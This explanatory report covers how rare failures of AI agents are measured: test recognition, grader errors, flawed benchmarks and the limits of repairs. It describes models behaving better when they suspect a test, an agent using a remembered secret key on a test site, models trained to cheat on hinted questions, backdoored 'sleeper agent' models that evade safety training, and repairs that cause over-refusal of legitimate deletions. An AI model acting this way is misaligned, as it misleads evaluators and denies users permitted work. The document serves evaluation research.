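The model classified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests, including those in mathematics and programming, as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to create a file called solution.py. These figures show that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested while it does the task. The 26.8% comes largely from one set of tests about sabotaging safety evaluations. In 8 of the 15 sets of scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested for alignment.

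Explicit statements of this kind are becoming more common in some models. The LessWrong forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives rates of 10% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

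A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. On one set of tests, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it knew it was being tested. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with correlations below 0.19. The signal may partly reflect other differences between the prompts, such as their style, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

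Companies also often show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summaries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares stated awareness in safety tests and real traffic, much as Williams and colleagues do. It cautions that a model that doesn't state such awareness may still be aware.

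### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its measured failure rate only if it changes what the model does. In the simplest case, the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the example agent recognises 99% of test tasks and never takes a damaging action in them, but otherwise fails once in 100,000 tasks. Its failure rate in tests is then 1 in 10 million. It would pass a zero-failure test of 300,000 tasks 97% of the time, compared with 5% if it could not recognise tests.

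*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, reports some evidence that fits this pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. But obvious dangers may both make a model more likely to suspect a test and be easier to avoid, which could explain the difference. In one case, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the unsafe instruction. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested did not appear to affect outcomes systematically.

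Changing a model's internal activity tests cause and effect more directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had improved its results, although suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less careful in general.

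Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes cases where Qwen3-32B's reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions from cases where it described a test of its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability. A test that appears to measure ability could therefore overstate how often the model would comply in real use.

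A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes improvement harder to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests. A tester can check this by presenting the same task in two forms, one recognisable as a test and one resembling real use, and comparing the failure rates.

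These experiments involve failures common enough to count in a few hundred or thousand runs. To measure how awareness affects a failure as rare as the example agent's, a developer would need millions of tasks in each form, or a reliable way to make the failure more common in both. A single correction factor is also unlikely to work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that different measures of awareness in open models are barely correlated, so a low score on one doesn't imply a small gap between tests and real use.

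### Cues that tests lack

A system can behave differently in tests even if it can't tell that it is being tested. Suppose the example agent deletes folders that nobody has opened for a year, even if the task doesn't mention them. The developer creates new folders for every test, so none is more than a few minutes old. The agent passes every test, and neither more tests of this kind nor retraining on equally new folders would reveal or correct the fault. If old folders appear in 1 real task in 100,000, the agent takes 10 damaging actions a day.

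Even the form of a sentence can act as a cue. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. A tester who uses only one form would miss this difference.

Researchers have also built such dependence deliberately. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a particular marker when it appears to be in a test. Adding a note to the system prompt that this was an evaluation made the marker more common, and adding a note that it was not brought the rate close to zero. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Adding a line about deployment may therefore do little to make a test look real.

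Realistic details don't always help either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Replaying real tasks avoids implausible ones and includes the cues in users' messages. For the example agent, the simulated file system would also have to preserve the dates when people last opened their folders.

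### Reliability for a particular user

Because the failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, it can differ widely between customers even in ordinary use. Customers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao therefore argues that reliability is a property of a model and its users together.

Suppose 1% of the example agent's tasks come from firms whose scanners put line breaks in folder names. If 1 in 1,000 of those firms' tasks involves such a folder, the average failure rate over all customers is still 1 in 100,000. But all the failures occur at the affected firms, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. An affected firm that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day loses about one folder a day.

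The occasional bad plan is spread more evenly across customers. It occurs only in disk-space requests, which make up a tenth of all tasks, so a customer who asks for nothing else has ten times the average failure rate, the highest rate possible. Differences between customers therefore matter most for failures that depend on rare inputs.

The mix of inputs can also change which model is more reliable, unless one model is less likely to fail on every input. Models often have different weaknesses. Zhao cites an assessment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. A second model that scored 75% on both sets would be worse for the first user and better for the other.

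How often a model fails also depends on how people phrase their requests. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a request's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Sclar's team chose the formats, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy varies between real users.

Zhao proposes that developers make each claim about a particular version, group of users and type of failure. In an invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The company's tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence is insufficient. The claim would also have a review date and a list of changes that require a new assessment.

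Testing such claims for each customer would be impractical at low failure rates. A firm with 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to collect 300,000 clean tasks, and the developer would probably have updated the agent by then. Known faults are easier to handle because the developer can measure once how often the agent fails on, for example, folders with line breaks. Each firm can then find what share of its tasks involve such folders and multiply the two figures to get its own failure rate from this fault.

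For unknown faults, the firm has to rely on tests of other people's tasks, and it may not know whether its own tasks are similar. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, leave out business accounts. Zhao presents the approach as a research proposal that nobody has yet validated as a whole. He adds that full agents need further work because their earlier actions and changing surroundings also affect the risk.

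## How can a rare failure be told from a grading error?

Every measured failure rate depends on a grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure). For example, OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations rely on model graders throughout. All graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a very good grader can flag far more good outputs than bad ones.

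### The base-rate problem

Sensitivity is the share of failures that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Suppose the example agent's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, so that it wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. Over a million tasks, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
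| Good outputs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the grader's flags is a real failure, and the measured failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Even an agent that never failed couldn't pass a zero-failure test of 300,000 tasks, because the grader would wrongly flag about 300 of them. For half the flags to be real failures, the grader's specificity (the share of successful tasks it correctly passes) would have to be about 99.9991%.

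Ignoring how rare failures are is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict unethical actions before they happen, allows for this by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that barely met both conditions would wrongly flag about 2.8% of good cases. If it had the same miss and false-flag rates on the example agent's tasks, only about 1 in 3,700 of its flags would mark a real failure.

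*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the image-sharing company Pinterest. If 0.1% of views are of content that breaks a rule, and a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Missed violations matter less, because missing a tenth of them lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's instructions to minimise false flags, while requiring it to catch a certain share of violations. The company also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until people have checked it.

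### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, they can correct for them. The measured rate q includes the failures that the grader catches and the good outputs that it wrongly flags:

q = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. In the example, q is 0.001009, so p is 0.000009/0.899, or 1 in 100,000. But the numerator is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the assumed specificity makes the estimate badly wrong.

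| Specificity the tester assumes | Estimated failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 12 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 1 |
| 99.89% | −10 |

A tester who replaces the negative estimate with zero would report a flawless agent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the grader. For rare failures, the standard error of their estimate is close to

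√(u/n + u/m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here u is the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly flags, n is the number of outputs it grades, and m is the number of good outputs that people also check to measure u. With a million graded outputs and 10,000 checked ones, the standard error is 35 failures per 100,000 tasks, or 35 times the true rate. Reducing it to half the true rate would take about 100 million graded outputs and 100 million checked ones. Without the automatic grader, people who made no mistakes could reach the same accuracy by checking 400,000 outputs. The correction is much more practical for ordinary benchmark scores, where a few hundred checked answers may be enough.

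A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the correction's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one correction for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

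Suppose retraining halves the example agent's failure rate but also makes its reports longer, and the grader now wrongly flags 0.12% of good outputs instead of 0.1%. If the correction still assumes 0.1%, the new version appears to fail 23 times in 100,000 tasks, so the improvement looks like a large increase in failures.

### Errors in benchmarks

A benchmark's grader is usually an answer key or a set of automatic tests. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, and the key's errors hide the much smaller difference between a model that fails once in 1,000 questions and one that fails once in 100,000.

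In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen popular benchmarks to find out what errors remained. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected those that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 27 were faulty. In one, the number of cattle stalls changed from ten to twenty partway through.

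Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting results on it because they thought the remaining errors were mostly noise. Cleaning the sample reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the original errors were real. On 8 of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused most of the apparent errors.

The noise had also hidden consistent failures. When asked which of two events happened second, three models from 2024 named the first event in over 85% of the questions the researchers generated. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and did so about 20% of the time when the right answer was prime.

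Automatic tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a real bug and pass tests that it can't see. Three experts vetted each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problems they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, so they rejected working solutions that used a different name.

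Models can also pass such tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered the required name from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken.

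| Benchmark | How the auditors chose what to inspect | Faulty items found |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Questions in a random sample of 300 that at least one model got wrong | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138, or at least 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter | 27.4% to 34.1% of all 731 |

None of these audits closely inspected a random sample of the items that looked sound, so the true shares of faulty items could be higher. Choosing items that models fail also biases an audit towards tests that are too strict. When a test accepts wrong solutions, models pass it and auditors have no reason to inspect it. The SWE-bench Pro filter wasn't limited to failed tasks, and the engineers found that tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

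*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, perhaps because a task whose tests check too little is broken but still solvable.

Kim, Gu and colleagues computed the answers for their mathematics templates, which avoids mistakes in a handwritten answer key. But a flaw in a template's wording appears in every question generated from it. The recipe template that led Qwen to convert cups into teaspoons gives a combined total of "teaspoons of sugar and cups of water", so a strict reviewer might blame the question for some of those failures.

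### Reviewing the flagged outputs

Finding false flags is often better than correcting for them statistically. In two-stage review, a cheap grader checks every task and people carefully review the ones it flags. For the example agent, they would have to review 1,009 tasks in a million, which would take about 34 hours at two minutes each.

The second stage also needs high specificity. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags leaves 10 of them alongside the 9 real failures. If three reviewers vote and their mistakes are independent, fewer than one false flag remains on average, but the work takes three times as long.

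A second automatic grader is cheaper. If both have to flag an output, there are fewer false flags but more missed failures, and if a flag from either is enough, the reverse is true. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured this on records of agents doing benchmark tasks. Two models graded each record from 0 to 3 for several kinds of flaw, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. The results for one flaw, giving the agent access to the answer, were as follows:

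| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| A flag from either | 75% | 80% |
| The average of both grades, rounded down | 39% | 96% |

Even with a specificity of 96%, a grader would wrongly flag 40,000 of every million tasks the example agent performs. The human reviewers could also see the models' grades, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

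Two graders help less if they make the same mistakes. For tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, the published figures imply that both models wrongly flagged the same good records about 3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been less than 1%.

### Estimating what the grader missed

Reviewing flagged outputs can't reveal the failures that the grader passed, so people have to estimate these by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Lawyers do this when they search large document collections, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A traditional sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the example agent's 999,000 unflagged tasks, 2 percentage points is about 20,000 failures. *The eDiscovery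 Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size may reveal a major failure of the search but can't guarantee its success.

A low miss rate can be misleading in the same way. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in software that runs AI models, two people reread 600 records that an initial filter had excluded. They found that four were relevant, so the filter had been right about 99.33% of the 600. If the same proportion of the agent's unflagged tasks were failures, about 6,700 failures would have been missed.

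Suppose the example agent's tester has confirmed 9 failures among the flags and wants to show that the grader caught at least half of all failures. The tester must then rule out 10 or more misses. If reviewers check a random fraction f of the unflagged tasks, the chance that they see none of k missed failures is about

(1 − f)ᵏ

To rule out 10 or more missed failures with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to read about 26% of the unflagged tasks, or 259,000, without finding a failure. At two minutes each, this would take one person more than four years. Reading a sample of 3,000 would take about 100 hours, but finding no failures in it would only rule out more than about 1,000 misses.

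Concentrating review on suspicious outputs reduces the work. Dobi and colleagues choose content with a probability that depends partly on a risk score, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the estimate also covers violations that the risk score misses. The example agent's tester can reduce the work further by using the command log. If only 2% of the unflagged tasks contain a deletion, wrongful deletions can occur only in those 20,000 tasks. Finding no wrongful deletions in a random sample of about 5,200 of them gives the same assurance as finding none in 259,000 tasks of all kinds, as long as the log records every deletion.

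Measuring the grader's sensitivity directly is also difficult. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases to measure it reasonably well, but had trouble finding them even after including more flagged records. The example agent would take 10 million tasks, on average, to produce 100 failures. A tester can plant failures instead, but the grader may recognise these more easily than real ones.

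### Checking what happened

An agent may report that it freed up space without mentioning that it deleted the wrong folder. A program that compares lists of all folders from before and after the task would detect the deletion, whatever the agent wrote. Checks like this can make both kinds of grading error much rarer, but the developer has to record the state of every system the agent can change, because lists of folders won't show that the agent also emailed the wrong person.

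The program also needs a rule for which changes are allowed. If it flags every deleted folder that the task didn't name, it will flag temporary folders the agent created and properly removed. If it ignores all folders marked as temporary, it will miss the deletion of a user's work stored in one of them. The SWE-bench tests also checked what programs did rather than what models wrote about them, but many were still wrong because they enforced requirements the task didn't state.

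### When graders disagree about what a failure is

In one record that Mohl and colleagues studied, an agent broke into a test website using a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. Neither the human reviewer nor the two models were sure whether this was cheating or fair use of public knowledge. People usually gave ambiguous records a grade of 1, which did not count as a flag, while the models often graded them higher. Some of the models' apparent false flags were therefore disagreements about which behavior to flag, rather than mistakes.

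Dobi and colleagues found that the content their grader wrongly flagged was rarely harmless and typically fell just short of breaking the written rule. They still count these flags as errors, because otherwise the measured rate would no longer match the policy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume people have settled any disagreements before anyone applies the correction formula.

For rare failures, disputed cases can easily outnumber clear ones. Suppose a user asks the example agent to clear out old drafts, and it deletes a folder called "drafts to keep" that nobody has opened for two years. If clear failures happen in 1 task in 100,000 and disputed deletions in 1 in 10,000, counting the disputed ones raises the failure rate from 1 to 11 in 100,000. Having more people vote on each case would make the verdicts more repeatable, but it wouldn't show which definition of failure users care about.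 The tester can report both rates and publish the rule that decides which cases count toward each.

A zero-failure test must end in either a pass or a fail, so the tester has to define what counts as a failure before seeing any results. Otherwise, if a single deletion in 300,000 tasks is disputed, the developer can choose whether the agent passes.

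## Why is each further cut in the failure rate harder?

Developers lower a failure rate by finding failures and repairing their causes. The most common failure modes tend to appear first, so early repairs remove a large part of the failure rate. The remaining failures are rarer, so they take longer to find and repairing them lowers the rate less. Repairing a learning system is also difficult because developers have to train it to behave differently and can't be sure what else the training will change.

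### A model of diminishing returns

Number the failure modes from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that mode i causes a failure on each use with probability

pᵢ = c / i^α

Here c is the rate of the most common mode, and α determines how quickly the others become rarer. The value of α has to be above 1, or the rates would add up to infinity.

The developer runs n random tests and perfectly repairs every mode that appears at least once. Mode i escapes all the tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, or about e^(−npᵢ). Modes much more common than 1 in n have almost certainly appeared, and much rarer ones almost certainly haven't. The boundary is where pᵢ = 1/n, at mode number

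I = (cn)^(1/α)

The remaining failure rate is roughly the sum of the rates beyond I. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

c · I^(1 − α) / (α − 1)

Substituting for I shows that the remaining rate is proportional to

n^−(1 − 1/α)

To divide the failure rate by ten, the developer has to run 10^(α/(α − 1)) times as many tests. That factor is 1,000 if α is 1.5, 100 if α is 2 and about 32 if α is 3, and it stays above 10 however large α is.

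Suppose an early version of the example agent has an α of 2 and a c of 1 in 1,000. Its most common failure mode occurs in 1 task in 1,000, the next in 1 in 4,000 and the tenth in 1 in 100,000. Before any repairs, the agent fails about once in 600 tasks. The table uses each mode's chance of being missed in testing, instead of the sharp boundary.

| Remaining failure rate | Random tests needed | Failure modes repaired |
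|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 79,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.9 million | 160 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 790 million | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 79 billion | 16,000 |

The agent does 7.9 million tasks in about eight days of normal operation, but 790 million would take more than two years. Also, once the failure rate is down to 1 in 100,000, repairing the next failure mode to appear removes on average only about 0.6% of the remaining failures.

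*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system that fit an α of about 2. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 80 times as much testing. The estimated times depend on a statistical model, but the number of failures alone gives nearly the same α. The data come from one program, although Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their own work.

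### When the model doesn't hold

The failure rate can fall faster if one repair removes many failure modes. The agent's failures on folder names with line breaks, tabs or quotation marks might all come from the program that passes its commands to the file system. Correcting that program would also remove modes that no test had yet revealed. A targeted search can also help by finding rare modes sooner than random tests would.

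The number of modes may also be limited. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show that if a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after usage t is at most

N / (e · t)

where e is about 2.718. A fault with rate p adds p · e^(−pt) to the expected rate, because it still matters only if it has not yet appeared. This contribution is largest when p is 1/t, where it equals 1/(e · t), and N faults can add at most N times as much. For a program with 1,000 faults, about 37 million tests would bring the expected rate to 1 in 100,000 or lower, whatever the rates of the individual faults. A tenfold reduction in this bound takes only ten times as much testing. But nobody can count a learned system's failure modes in advance, and there may be too many for the bound to be useful.

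Imperfect repairs have the opposite effect. Reliability engineers such as Hall (2008) account for this with a fix effectiveness factor, the share of a mode's failures that its repair removes. If each repair to the early version of the agent removed 90% of a mode's failures, the repaired modes would still cause about one failure in 6,000 tasks. Finding more of the rare modes wouldn't help much until the developer had repaired the common ones again. To reach one failure in 100,000 tasks with one repair per mode, the repairs would have to be more than 99.4% effective.

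A repair can also add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The failure rate may then stop falling. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reports that most reliability growth data show a short period of frequent failures, followed by a long period with a low but constant failure rate.

### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

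In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in these large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, puts the share at more than 60%, perhaps because he includes the next-rarest group of faults. He uses the finding to explain how software with thousands of faults can still be reliable.

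The figure of one third is more plausible as a share of the faults than as a share of the customers' reports, which is how Ladkin (2005) gives it in *Taking Software Seriously*. On his reading, these very rare faults would cause a large share of users' problems and be well worth repairing. But Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing software in advance came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, likewise summarise his result as showing that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most failures in use.

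Adams advised typical users not to install fixes in advance for most faults discovered after the software had been in use for hundreds of months, but to wait until a fault caused them a problem. Preparing, distributing and installing a fix costs money, and the fix may contain a new error. A fix for a 5,000-year fault has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a problem at an installation in a given year. If one fix in 1,000 introduces an equally serious fault that appears within the year, installing the fix does more harm than good.

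Having more users doesn't change this comparison. With 50,000 installations, the original fault would cause about 10 problems a year, but a bad fix would also reach all 50,000. Severity can change the comparison: if the fault destroys hospital records and the likely side effects of a fix are minor, the fix may be worthwhile even if the fault surfaces once in 5,000 years.

### Does every nine cost the same?

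Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years.

In the power-law model, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes more work than the last. With an α of 2, each cut takes 100 times as many tests and 10 times as many repairs as the one before. The number of repairs per cut stays the same only if every repair removes the same fraction of the remaining failure rate.

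The six programs that Butler and Finelli analysed roughly followed that pattern. Their fitted lines imply that each fix divided the failure rate by about 1.7 in the program that improved most slowly and by about 37 in the one that improved fastest. In the program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008, the factor was about 4, so each nine took between one and two fixes. But each bug took about four times as many tests to find as the one before. Karpathy's claim could therefore be true of fixing bugs but not of testing for them.

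Each nine could also take the same amount of calendar time. If a company's fleet and its tools for analysing recorded drives improve quickly enough, the company might run 100 times as many tests every two years as in the previous two, and gain a nine each time. Karpathy doesn't define work or give measured failure rates, so we can't tell from his remark which model is right. He mainly offers it as a warning that a demonstration can work 90% of the time and still be several nines short of a usable product.

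### No faulty line to correct

If an ordinary program splits folder names at line breaks, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, change it and check which other parts of the program use it. The example agent's network has no such line, because the way it handles a folder name depends on a huge number of learned values, many of which also affect other tasks. The developer can only choose the examples or rewards that a training program uses to adjust those values.

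Retraining can change an agent's behaviour on any task, including those it used to do well. This undermines the usual methods for predicting how reliability will grow. The US National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that models of reliability growth generally assume that repairs are the only change between tests.

Rare failures also provide little signal for training. A million training episodes drawn from ordinary tasks would contain about 10 damaging actions. If each reduced the total reward by as much as one successful task adds, eliminating all of them would raise the average reward per episode by only 0.00001. A change that let the agent finish one more task in 10,000 would raise it by ten times as much, even if it made wrongful deletions slightly more common.

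The problem is especially clear in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model answers the same request several times, and the training program scores each answer by its

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The example agent makes its bad plan in 1 of 10,000 answers to a disk-space request. With four answers per group, only about 1 group in 2,500 would contain a bad plan to learn from.

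Developers can raise that share by training on failures they have already found. But the agent may then learn too narrow a lesson. After training on folder names with one line break in the middle, it might still fail when the break comes at the end or when there are two breaks.

The agent may also learn too broad a lesson and start refusing legitimate deletions. If a repair eliminated all 10 damaging actions a day but made the agent refuse 1 in 1,000 reasonable requests, about 1,000 users would be turned away each day. A test that counted only wrongful deletions would miss these refusals and show a perfect repair. Whether the repair is an improvement depends on how much worse a lost folder is than a refusal.

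An agent retested on the same failures it was trained on can do well mainly by memorising them, a problem that Uesato and colleagues met with one of their humanoid agents. Developers can instead keep some failures out of training and use them for testing. Holding out whole types, such as every name with a tab, works best because a random selection would include near copies of the training examples. Good results on those types suggest that the repair generalises, but showing that a rare failure has become rarer in ordinary use still takes a very large sample.

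### Training on failures found by attackers

In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that make the system fail, the developer trains the system on those inputs, and the search starts again with the new version.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training to make failures extremely rare. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes a classifier that checked a language model's continuations of stories and rejected any in which someone was injured. On ordinary stories, filtering with the original classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations from 2.4% to about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. This was close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure, so tests on ordinary stories couldn't reliably show much further improvement.

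Adversarial training raised the average time contractors needed to find a passage that fooled the classifier from 20 minutes to 44 when they worked by hand, and from 13 minutes to 26 when they used a tool that suggested changes to the text. If attackers find failures at a steady pace, doubling the time is like halving the failure rate, which adds only about 0.3 of a nine.

Adversarial training can also hide a failure instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert a security flaw when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the adversarial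 inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

The example agent could develop a similar problem without anyone planting it. Suppose it sometimes fails on many kinds of unusual folder name, and testers find every kind except names with line breaks. Training on the testers' examples might leave it failing only on line breaks, so its failure rate would be lower but the remaining fault would be harder to find.

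*Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such well-hidden behaviour, because the researchers implanted it deliberately. A later paper, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), reports that latent adversarial training removed implanted behaviours more effectively than ordinary training, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. In this method, a program alters a model's internal numbers to push it towards bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well anyway. The researchers used a targeted version, so the trainers still had to know what kind of bad behaviour to push the model towards.

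### Repairs that later training undoes

A repair also has to survive the next round of training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave models a known fault, removed it in several ways and then trained the models further to see whether it came back.

In their main experiment, they taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The prompt contained a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. The cheating rate was the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but answered with the suggested wrong option when the hint was present. Before any repair, the rate for gpt-oss-20b was 70.3%.

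The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a variant of GRPO. It collects cheating answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and has the model under repair continue from there. A continuation earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer. This trains the model to recover from a mistake it has already begun to make, as well as to answer from the start. For the example agent, some training episodes would start with a plan that already names the wrong folder.

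The table compares the cheating rates of gpt-oss-20b under PEARL, ordinary GRPO, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of correct answers.

| Method | Straight after the repair | After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After training on 2,000 examples, most of them of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
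| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The unrelated examples contained no cheating, yet they roughly doubled the cheating rate after every repair. A developer who fixes a fault in the example agent and then retrains the agent to write better summaries would therefore need to check for the old fault again. PEARL was not always the most durable method; on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better against the 2,000 examples, perhaps because its training data directly targeted the hints.

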